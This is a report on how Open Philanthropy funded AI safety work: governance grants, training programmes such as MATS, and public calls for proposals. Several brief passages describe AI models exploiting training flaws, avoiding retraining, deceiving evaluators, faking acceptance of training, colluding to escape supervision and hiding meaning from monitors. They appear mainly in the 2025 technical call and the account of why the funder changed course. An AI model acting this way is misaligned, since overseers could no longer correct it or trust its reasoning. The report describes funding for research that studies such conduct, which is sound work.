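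The rest of the programme funded people and institutions, through scholarships, career advice, and organisations that train and advise officials. These grants can be useful under many views of what policy should be, because well-informed officials can act once the right course becomes clearer, while people campaigning for a particular law have to choose a side at the start. It is still uncertain whether such grants do more good than harm, because the people they help may later promote a harmful policy or speed up AI development. Staff had already recognised this danger in the CSET grant.

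### Three shortages that reinforced one another

Some months later Muehlhauser wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a franker piece for readers who already knew the field. He reported that his programme had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants to spend money as fast as it wanted. He attributed this partly to how few people shared the programme's longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a major priority. He guessed that a few thousand people in the world had this as their main concern, and that far fewer had the skills and interest to work on AI governance.

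Most of the money therefore went to people who did not share that outlook. This would not have been an obstacle if Muehlhauser could have told them what he wanted to achieve, but often he could not. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, and found very little agreement even on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk. He thought there might be less agreement than there had been a few years earlier. He also could not easily hand the problem to outside researchers. Unless they were thinking about the very long term themselves, it was hard to define studies for them that would clarify these goals.

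In the three-input model, the number of fundable teams depends partly on knowledge of what to aim for. Many capable policy groups existed, but the funder could not tell which of their projects would help. More money would have done little to resolve that uncertainty, and more grantmakers would have faced it too. Better knowledge could have made some of those groups good candidates for grants, with no need to train new people.

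Muehlhauser was cautious about how soon such knowledge would come. He and others had tried for years to provide it, and he was not sure they had made much difference. He advised people interested in the field to gain skills and build credibility in government or other institutions, so they could act when the choices became clearer. A new fellowship in technology policy was one way to start. He guessed that the decisive period, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

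### How far the funder has changed its mind

In their 2025 account, Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and the speed of AI progress to show how uncertain the early years had been. By then they were much more willing to favor particular policies. They valued proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety and security practices, naming California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They also thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states. In 2016 Karnofsky had thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that stage, but in 2025 his successors wrote that governments could and should use many of their existing policy tools.

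They attributed the change mainly to developments in AI. Systems had become much more capable, company leaders had acknowledged catastrophic risks, and researchers had observed models exploiting flaws in their training or acting to avoid being retrained. Governments had also begun to treat AI as a matter of national competition. Some of the evidence came from work that Open Philanthropy had funded, but much of the added clarity seems to have come from watching the technology develop. This supports the early decision to invest in people and institutions that could respond later, but gives less support to the hope that strategic research alone would identify the right goals in advance.

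Berger and Oehlsen still described substantial disagreement among experts, remained sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks, and continued to fund people who disagreed with them and with one another. Their summary of the early years covers academic research, policy institutions and efforts to train new people, but omits the OpenAI grant. They still saw a severe shortage of talent and institutions ten years after Open Philanthropy began trying to relieve it.

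## Training and recruiting people for AI safety

Open Philanthropy's staff have long believed that too few capable people work on catastrophic risks from AI. Berger and Oehlsen contrasted AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers, and with nuclear safety, which has decades of institutional knowledge. The new university centres and policy institutes gave people somewhere to work, but someone still had to find them, interest them in the subject and train them.

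The capacity-building team funds this work and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal (2026) explained the reasoning behind the team's grants in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She is one of the team's 11 staff, who make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers.

### Why recruiting might beat research

Bergal starts from an argument known in the field as the multiplier effect. Someone could spend a little time on safety work, or use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If both have 40 working years ahead and the persuasion takes one year, the field gets 79 years of work instead of 40.

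Most attempts to recruit people fail, and some recruits would have entered the field anyway. If one attempt in ten succeeds and half of the recruits would have entered anyway, a year of recruiting adds two years of work on average. If only one in twenty succeeds, it adds one year, which the recruiter could have contributed by doing research instead. Recruiting can therefore be worthwhile even when most attempts fail, but this depends on two rates that are hard to measure. It also depends on the new recruits finding something useful to do.

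Bergal's main claim is that the first rate is high, because programmes that are fairly easy to run reliably change people's careers. In 2021 she split her time between technical safety grants and capacity building. She moved to capacity building full-time because she thought that team was several times more effective, perhaps ten times. She believes the choice of technical grants has improved a good deal since then, but still argues that many of the people Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar employers are now hiring would do more good by starting or joining a capacity-building organisation.

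Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told her he did not know how many of them had the ability, but he agreed that those who did should seriously consider it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also ranks this among the most important careers for reducing AI risk. Bergal's team helps fund 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, so the charity's agreement isn't independent support.

### From first contact to a senior role

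Programmes can reach people at several stages of their careers. Students often first meet the subject through a friend, a book or a university group, which may run weekly discussions and weekend retreats. Open Philanthropy has supported organisers of these groups through its University Organizer Fellowship. Some of its larger grants at this stage went to 80,000 Hours, including $1,125,000 to hire staff, raise salaries and expand its marketing (Open Philanthropy, 2017). By October 2024, a single general support grant to the charity came to $6.6 million. Open Philanthropy also lists marketing grants of $2.4 million in 2023 and $2.7 million in 2025.

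BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, teaches online courses in technical safety and AI governance. ML4Good runs short residential bootcamps in Europe, and ARENA trains about 30 people at a time in the engineering skills that safety experiments require. The doctoral fellowship that Dewey was preparing in 2017 was a much slower investment because a doctorate takes years, and the student may still choose another subject afterwards. Open Philanthropy also offered individuals money for study or projects that would prepare them to improve the long-term future.

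Research mentorship comes next. MATS, which Stanford students started while studying full-time, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for 12 weeks. MATS says it has trained 446 fellows in four years. In summer 2026, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and help from a research manager. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people per cohort. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, and ERA runs a similar programme in Cambridge.

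Getting the first job is often the hardest step in policy work. Many posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a home in Washington or Brussels, and much of the necessary knowledge comes only from working in government. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks, and these placements have attracted political criticism. Żurek counted 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance roles in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). Far fewer programmes help experienced managers or engineers move into senior posts.

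In Bergal's account, Marius Hobbhahn went through most of these stages. In his first week at university in 2015, someone gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for research alongside his doctorate. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. He also credits the grant, which removed his worries about money, and the people who urged him to try. Everyone who helped him could count Apollo as their own success, so adding up the successes that separate programmes report would count the same career several times.

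### From effective altruism to AI safety

The capacity-building team began by supporting the effective altruism movement. The 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours was one of a few intended to expand it. In 2021 the team invited proposals for programmes to engage young people who seemed well suited to improving the long-term future, and for projects to spread related ideas.

*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) still listed the programme as "effective altruism community growth (with a focus on longtermism)". Its grants in 2022 paid for scholarships, university organisers, new courses and translations of effective altruist writing. The programme's spending roughly tripled that year, then fell in 2023 to about twice its 2021 level.

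In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, a large donor to many of the same causes. The team took applications from people and projects that had lost their funding. By the time Berger (2024) described this work in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, the programme had been renamed Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. One reason may have been that FTX's founder had been a prominent effective altruist, but the field was also changing. Bergal observes that many more people entered through effective altruism before 2023, while newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly.

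In August 2024, Rose and Bergal made the new direction explicit in a call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which covered training programmes, events, groups and media projects. This call and a companion call for work on catastrophic risks and effective altruism replaced the 2021 call. Rose and Bergal wanted people from both inside and outside computer science, and thought that information security and the governance of computing power might be neglected. Their hypothetical examples included a retreat for law students and a conference for economists.

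The new approach also suited AI governance, where Muehlhauser had said that very few people shared his programme's longtermism. A lawyer or security engineer can take AI risk seriously without accepting a philosophy about the distant future. By 2026 Bergal still wanted retreats for promising students, but she was also asking for events to bring opposing camps together, workshops for policymakers and journalists, and programmes in the San Francisco area for mid-career professionals.

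### What people in the field credit

The team has twice surveyed people in and around the field about what brought them there. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports on the first survey, which 217 people completed between September and November 2020. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers. It favoured recent entrants, although most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018. The central questions were about what had most increased the good respondents expected to do.

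Respondents spread credit much more evenly than Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel had expected. The two had thought that a few efforts might matter more than 100 times as much as the rest. Among the 34 influences listed in the survey, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other content 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. One measure also counted conversations with particular people, which received about 30% of the credit. University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to all groups.

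The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including staff at AI laboratories and safety organisations and people early in their careers. For one question, respondents had to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current path.

| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
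| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS, then called SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGISF, an online safety course | 5 | 2% |

60% of the respondents named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding. Bergal acknowledges that this share may be too high. The team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and people answering a funder's survey may think of the funder's grantees first. She also stresses that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

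Few respondents named MATS or online courses, probably because most had chosen their paths before these programmes grew large. MATS and BlueDot are now among the team's biggest grantees, so the survey is better evidence for the university groups and career advice of a few years ago than for much of what the team funds today.

Both surveys also reached mainly people who had stayed involved. Rose pointed out that they provide little information about people who lost interest or were put off by the community. Without those people, it is hard to tell whether a group influenced its members or only came into contact with them. If half of the students who were likely to care about AI risk happened to join a university group, many later researchers would remember the group as important even if it had changed few of their decisions.

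### Alumni outcomes without a comparison

Training programmes publish the share of their former participants who now work in AI safety. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She used AI to find their published claims and checked each figure herself.

| Programme | Published outcome | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
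| MATS | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | No comparison group |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to such work | Appears only in recruitment posts |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates enter "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, denominator or method |

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any similar group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that the camp had done so because it was struggling to raise money. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. The funder may therefore know much more than outsiders,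 who cannot check its reasoning.

MATS publishes more data on its outcomes than most training programmes. In its 2024 alumni survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" is such a weak claim. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* also reports that 10% thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer it, and that their views of the programme's effect were subjective.

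Thomas-Walters also points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway. Her point has some force, but someone willing to work unpaid may still have no way of finding a good supervisor.

She proposes a cheap way to learn more. Most programmes score their applicants and reject the great majority, and those just above and just below the cut-off are probably very similar. A researcher could check, mostly from public profiles, how many in each group work full-time on AI safety 18 months later. A large gap at the cut-off would suggest that the programme made the difference. This method, known as regression discontinuity, needs many applicants near the cut-off, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

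A contributor from ML4Good objected that the comparison would miss the people who matter most. The contributor expected the best three participants in a cohort of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and no such applicant narrowly misses a place. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, so a funder would learn more from the study about whether to expand a programme than about whether to have one at all. Rejected applicants may also join a similar fellowship elsewhere, so the study could find little difference even if fellowships as a whole were essential. About a fifth of the alumni of nine leading fellowships have attended more than one.

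Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the best MATS applicants for one round. Kidd resisted, because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and because he thinks there are too few years left to weaken a cohort for an experiment. But Thomas-Walters's design would use decisions that programmes have already made, so it would not weaken any cohort. ML4Good responded to her audit by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

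Coefficient Giving may also ask for better evidence of results. It says that in 2026 a separate careers programme awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations. Its staff found that applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and were considering a project to set clearer standards.

### What one additional researcher costs

The share of participants who would have entered the field anyway has a large effect on a programme's value for money. Let *c* be the cost per participant, *p* the share who end up working in the field, and *a* the share of those people who would have done so regardless. Then

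*cost per additional researcher = c / (p × (1 − a)).*

The MATS stipend and computing budget come to $27,000 per fellow, and about 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety. The values of *a* below are assumptions.

| For every 100 fellows | If 25% would have come anyway | If 75% would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends and computing | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Alumni in the field | 80 | 80 |
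| Would have entered anyway | 20 | 60 |
| Additional researchers | 60 | 20 |
| Cost per additional researcher | $45,000 | $135,000 |

Both costs are too low because they leave out housing, meals, travel and staff. Including these would raise both by the same proportion. Nobody has published the evidence needed to choose between the two columns.

Kidd says that the main purpose of MATS is to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. The calculation can include this by assuming that each additional researcher stays for five years and that MATS brings everyone else in six months earlier. In the first column, the 60 additional researchers contribute 300 years of work and the earlier arrivals add 10. In the second, the 20 additional researchers contribute 100 years and the earlier arrivals add 30. Speed therefore matters most when a programme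 adds few new people, but on these assumptions the second column still totals only 130 years, compared with 310 in the first.

Thomas-Walters also points out that if an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme has changed who holds the job without adding to the field's work. If this were true of half of the additional researchers in the second column, the cost of each would rise to $270,000. To find out, evaluators would have to ask employers whom else they had considered. Employers may benefit even when a programme adds nobody, because they can learn from a fellowship which applicants are good without having to assess everyone themselves.

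### Recruits who speed up AI development

Some people who enter through safety programmes go on to work on making AI more capable. In a 2025 comment on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Michael Dickens cited data showing that 80% of MATS alumni work on safety and 10% on capabilities, and he thought 10% was too high. Holly Elmore objected to recruiting for Anthropic at all, and suspected that the overall return might be negative. A commenter on *EA meta funding landscape report* blamed 80,000 Hours more than any other organisation for the effective altruists who work on AI capabilities.

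One common reply starts from the small size of the safety field. A commenter on Bergal's post imagined a programme that added 500 people each to a group of 10,000 capabilities researchers and a group of 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. This is reassuring only if the ratio matters more than the speed of AI progress, which the programme would also increase.

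A better test is to compare the harm that one capabilities researcher does with the good that one safety researcher does. In the data Dickens cited, there were eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit, so a programme does harm overall only if one capabilities recruit does more harm than eight safety recruits do good. A commenter who referred to MATS alumni as "our alumni" guessed that one typical safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps only 10. But critics such as Elmore would not count everyone in a safety job as a benefit. If safety staff help a laboratory release more powerful models sooner, some of the eight should be counted as doing harm.

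Averages may also hide the largest effects. Another commenter argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people to think about catastrophic risk, and that these efforts had therefore probably done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who blames the movement for the laboratories must also credit it with the people who have spent years warning about them, though he still thought it plausible that the net effect was negative.

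Habryka would judge programmes by where they send people. He favours those that help others understand what is happening, and distrusts those that lead people to places where the incentives favour more powerful AI. This distinction is more useful to a grantmaker than a verdict on capacity building as a whole because a grantmaker can act on it, though programmes would have to publish which employers their alumni join and what they do there.

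Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm in other ways, such as by misrepresenting the ideas, alienating potentially sympathetic people, or giving influence to the wrong individuals. She names Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of substantial harm. She thinks the benefits have been larger, but says this is her personal best guess.

### Who gets recruited

In the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit given to groups. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and thought 16 would have been the best age for them. A funder following these results closely would look for younger students at a few famous universities.

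But Open Philanthropy had invited people its own staff and advisers knew and thought promising. If those people already came mostly from a few universities, the groups there would get credit in the results regardless of what groups elsewhere had achieved. Some groups had also existed for much longer than others. Rose saw the unevenness partly as an opportunity, since the results suggested that groups at Princeton and MIT could have much more effect than they had so far.

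Recruitment later widened in some respects. The 2024 call sought people from many professions, and BlueDot's courses are open to people far from any leading university. Research fellowships, however, select mainly for research ability, and Żurek found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, so they probably reject many good candidates more or less by chance. Żurek suggests that programmes could send their strongest rejected applicants straight to interviews elsewhere.

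Wider recruitment draws people away from useful work in other careers. One reader told Bergal about dozens of people in fields such as public health who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes are not enough to show that such moves are usually wise, and estimates of the multiplier effect rarely subtract the good that recruits would have done elsewhere.

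### Juniors, mentors and managers in 2026

The most serious objection to training more people is that the field cannot use them. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, a large number for such a small field. Many of them will need supervision from senior researchers who are already busy.

MATS's John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage of people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations often hire only people who can work independently, even when they have money for more staff. Because a bad hire takes up so much of senior researchers' limited attention, employers rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust. A fellowship can lead to such a recommendation, which helps its alumni but does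 not create more supervisors.

AI is adding to the pressure on juniors. Interviewees said that experienced engineers use AI agents better because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. They expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior technical work and more for judgement about what to research. One of Bergal's readers guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year may never catch up with AI systems at research. Others replied that this mattered less for policy and communications, and that some students do useful work within a year of becoming interested.

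Teichman did not set out to produce statistics, and he interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical research. His main finding is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for MATS, whose business is training early-career researchers. Żurek's review of about three years of published material reached a similar conclusion about technical research, but it is not fully independent because it relied partly on Teichman's interviews.

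But she also found that several fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, so there may be a shortage of applicants who meet the standard even among juniors. Nearly half of the posts at AI laboratories on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, which few programmes teach. She found little recent evidence of any kind about governance.

The clearest gap is in training for non-research roles, such as operations and management, where programmes will train only about 300 people in 2026. Żurek reports that advertisements for these jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Senior operations managers who also understand AI safety are the hardest to find, and an organisation without one may be unable to take on more researchers. Founders and grantmakers also appear scarce.

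Employers' impressions are weak evidence of how severe these shortages are. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring how long posts stay vacant, how often employers readvertise them and how many applicants employers receive per hire. A funder with hundreds of grantees is well placed to collect these figures and could use them to decide which programmes to expand.

Adding places for juniors will help only if somebody can supervise them. A typical MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. Programs can save mentors time by hiring research managers, who keep projects on course and help fellows with problems that do not require a leading scientist. Żurek argues that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. If so, the field could recruit experienced managers from elsewhere instead of waiting years for its own juniors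 to become senior.

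## Inviting proposals in public

Training programmes take years to add experienced people to a field. Many people in other fields already have the skills to do useful work on AI safety, and a funder can reach them sooner by publicly announcing what it wants to pay for. Open Philanthropy added money to the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals in 2015, and from 2021 it issued a series of its own calls for research and governance.

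A request for proposals (RFP) suits a funder that knows which questions it wants answered and believes that people its staff have never met could answer them. Staff can't write a useful RFP without knowing what they want, and if they already know everyone who could do the work, contacting those people directly is quicker. An RFP also brings in many proposals at about the same time, which makes them easier to compare.

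In the three-input model, a call for proposals raises the number of fundable teams (*T*) the funder can find, but it adds no grantmakers, and each application takes some of their time.

### Alignment research in universities, 2021

Dewey had approached academics one at a time because he found Open Philanthropy's interests hard to explain in writing. By 2021 his colleagues were ready to try, and Open Philanthropy invited proposals on alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems more capable than their designers reliably try to do what the designers intended. The projects had to involve deep learning.

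Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal warned that if developers train advanced systems by having people reward good behaviour, those people may be unable to judge very complex work. The systems could also learn to deceive their evaluators. Applicants to the call could propose ways to measure such risks, improve human feedback, understand what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), or make models truthful and honest.

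Open Philanthropy showed a draft of its call for proposals to readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, but warned them that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions. The final version let each applicant ask for up to $1 million over two years, more than the $750,000 in the draft. Applicants had to send a description of two to five pages by 10 January 2022. Staff planned to narrow the pool by late February and make final decisions by late March.

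The call led to $16,604,737 in grants, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Good Ventures names 24 recipients, an average of about $690,000 each if the list is complete. All but one worked at universities or similar academic institutes, including Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Eight worked on truthfulness, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring and forecasting risks, and one on something else.

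The call reached the mainstream academics Karnofsky had wanted to attract in 2016, but the list of recipients can't show how far the money changed their research. Staff had worried since 2017 that academics would relabel existing work as safety research. Truthfulness and human feedback were natural subjects for people who already studied language models, while measuring catastrophic risks was probably less familiar. Berger was later disappointed with the returns on technical grants, possibly including these, but he did not single out this call.

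### Benchmarks and forecasts, 2023

The next constraint was a shortage of evidence. After GPT-4 appeared, some experts expected AI to outperform people at almost every task within decades, while others expected only a modest impact. In *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, who managed Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at the time, announced two calls for proposals meant to narrow this disagreement.

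The larger call was for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most existing benchmarks measured how well a chatbot answered self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that tested agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project, over six months to two years.

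Cotra and her colleagues set three main criteria. A benchmark needed construct validity, meaning that its scores reflected ability at real work. Its hardest tasks had to be consequential, ideally taking a professional at least a few hours. Scores should also rise gradually as models improve, so that observers get some warning. The staff would accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders or contained only ten or twenty tasks if that helped meet these criteria.

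This call stated its purpose more exactly than most in the series. It funded $25 million in grants before closing in July 2024. Some of the resulting benchmarks were soon useful. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected* records that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes used LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills, and Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, before the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Berger added that OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks too.

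The benchmarks also aged quickly. By early 2025 an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories its testers reported. Models may well have learned to do a two-year project's tasks by the time it finishes.

A second problem was that a good test of agents also helps people who want to build better ones. Staff had considered this before launching the call and judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. They excluded proposals whose main aim was to improve agents. But *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that at least two grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described building intelligent agents as his goal. The eligibility rule covered only the project, not the researcher's other work.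 That may be unavoidable, since the people best able to test agents often build them, but some of the money probably supported groups that also advance AI capabilities.

The companion call covered almost any other way of studying the real-world effects of language models. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* suggested randomised trials of workers' productivity, opinion polls, interviews with companies that use AI, collections of case studies and surveys of expert forecasts. Staff warned that these proposals would vary more in value, so they expected to reject more of them and take longer to review the rest. The call closed in May 2024 after Open Philanthropy had made $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic impact.

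The same people launched both calls on the same day, and the narrow one led to more than twelve times as much spending as the open one. This doesn't show that narrow topics work better, because benchmarks are expensive to build and staff steered anyone with a suitable idea towards the benchmark call. A cheap survey may have produced as much knowledge per dollar.

### A standing invitation in AI governance

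In 2020 Muehlhauser had found it hard to define studies that would help outside researchers work out what AI policy should aim for. By 2024 his team had enough specific questions to launch its first call. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* covered six subjects:

- technical methods that make governance possible, such as tracking computing power;
- government policies worked out in enough detail to debate;
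- safety practices for leading AI companies;
- international agreements;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis of how transformative AI might arrive and what could go wrong.

Applicants could seek money for research, training programmes, events or the general running of an existing organisation. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Staff looked for a good record, sound strategic judgement and a convincing account of how the project would reduce catastrophic risk. They preferred researchers at established institutions and discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims.

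The first form was meant to take no more than an hour, and the full proposal another two to six. Staff reviewed applications as they arrived and hoped to answer most first forms within a week. With an applicant's permission, they could share the application with more than 20 other donors. These donors did not act on most of the recommendations they received, but Open Philanthropy expected them to give more than $50 million to the area in 2024.

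By October 2024 the call had attracted more applications than the staff could handle, many of which they described as strong. They kept the call open but raised the standard, acknowledging that they would now reject some proposals they would previously have taken further. The notices about the call don't include a total for the resulting grants, so it is hard to say what this large effort achieved.

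### Harder tests, early 2025

Governance also created a need for better benchmarks. Some AI developers had made "if-then commitments", promises to take certain precautions if their models became capable enough to be dangerous. These promises work only if tests can show when a model has reached that point. In early 2025 Catherine Brewer and Alex Lawsen launched a call for proposals to build better tests, study how to interpret the results, and find ways for outside evaluators to examine a model without compromising its security.

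Coefficient Giving said that tests should include tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days. It wanted a high score to be convincing evidence that a model could do serious harm, whereas earlier tests could at best show that a weak model was safe. The call for proposals covered AI research, cyberattacks, and the ability to undermine human oversight or adapt quickly to hostile surroundings.

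FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, showed how quickly AI models were improving. Leading models scored less than 2% when it first came out, and OpenAI's o3 soon scored 25%. A year after the call, Berger reported that METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, was struggling to continue because the models were exhausting its supply of tasks. One round of grants can't solve this problem, so a funder has to keep paying for new tests, or for research that predicts performance without them.

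### The $40 million technical call

The largest call by planned budget opened at about the same time. In Berger's diagnosis, which he explained a year later, more capable models had made it easier to study safety by experiment, so technical progress now depended less on finding useful lines of research and more on money and talent. If that was right, a public call was a natural choice, because staff could describe the problems and ask who wanted to work on them.

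Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good. Staff marked their favourite topics with a star and those for which they would set a high bar with a dagger. They advised applicants with a choice to avoid the latter.

| Group | Topics | Starred | Daggered | Example |
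|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Finding inputs that make an agent pursue goals its developers tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Studying when a model pretends to accept its training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using signals inside a model to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of behaviour too rare to appear in tests |
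| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New ideas for aligning systems far more capable than people |

Adversarial research, the group with the most stars, works like a security exercise. One team tries to make an AI system follow a set of safety rules very reliably, and another looks for cases where it breaks them. In control evaluations, one of the starred topics, researchers assume that the models may be untrustworthy and test whether people could still stop them from working together to escape supervision. Another starred topic in the second group concerns models that reason in writing before they answer. If a model can hide extra meaning in that text, people who read it to check the model's intentions will miss that meaning.

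Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff expected to reply within two weeks and invite promising applicants to send a full proposal, preferably within six weeks. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call might be enough. A larger grant required more discussion, with a decision about two months after the full proposal. An applicant who took the full six weeks could therefore wait about four months in total, not counting legal checks.

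Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. At the small end, a graduate student could ask for credits to run experiments on a company's models. Other grants could pay for a project of six months to two years, equip a new professor's laboratory or support an existing non-profit. Staff would also provide seed money for new research organisations, but investigate those proposals more thoroughly and hold them to a higher standard. They limited overheads to 10% of direct costs.

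Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and asked people to apply even if they were unsure their project fitted. The main deadline was 15 April 2025. The form stayed open until 15 July for applicants whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Others could still apply then, but they faced a high bar and slower replies because most staff had moved on to other stages of the work. To spread out the reading, staff later dropped a July deadline for full proposals and kept considering them into August and September, with a rising standard.

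### What came of it

Berger credited the call with helping to raise the team's technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. These totals include renewals and other grants unrelated to the call. There are no published figures for the total awarded through the call or the number of applications, although the call was partly meant to measure demand. Other funders would have found both figures useful.

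The closest thing to a retrospective is *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), by Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the team. He thought impact per dollar had stayed about the same while the team roughly tripled its staff and grants. If so, the new proposals were as good on average as the old ones, which is encouraging given how fast the team grew. But this was the team's own impression, in a post that invited readers to join the team.

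Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better proposals. He wrote calls for them, pitched research ideas to promising people and encouraged applicants to be more ambitious. Jason Gross, for example, asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal a $1 million grant to start something larger, and they founded Theorem, a company that develops methods for proving that software does what it should. They told him that they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

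Another member of the team believed that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, which is what a public call is meant to achieve. The list of topics also helped people who never applied. One commenter on Mendel's post used it to help newcomers choose experiments to try and skills to learn.

### Choosing a design

The calls differed in ways that affect how much work they create and who applies. None of the notices gives the number of applications received.

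| Call | Main shortage | Usual grant | First form and timing | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2021 | Academics working on alignment | Up to $1M over two years | 2–5 pages, fixed deadline | $16.6M, 24 named recipients |
| Agent benchmarks, 2023 | Evidence of what agents can do | $0.3M–$3M | Expression of interest, open for eight months | $25M |
| Real-world effects, 2023 | Evidence of AI's effects | Not given | Expression of interest, open for six months | $2M |
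| AI governance, 2024 | Detailed policy work and strategic analysis | $200K–$2M a year | About an hour, continuous review | No total |
| Capability evaluations, 2025 | Harder tests and outside access | Not given | About an hour, continuous review | No total |
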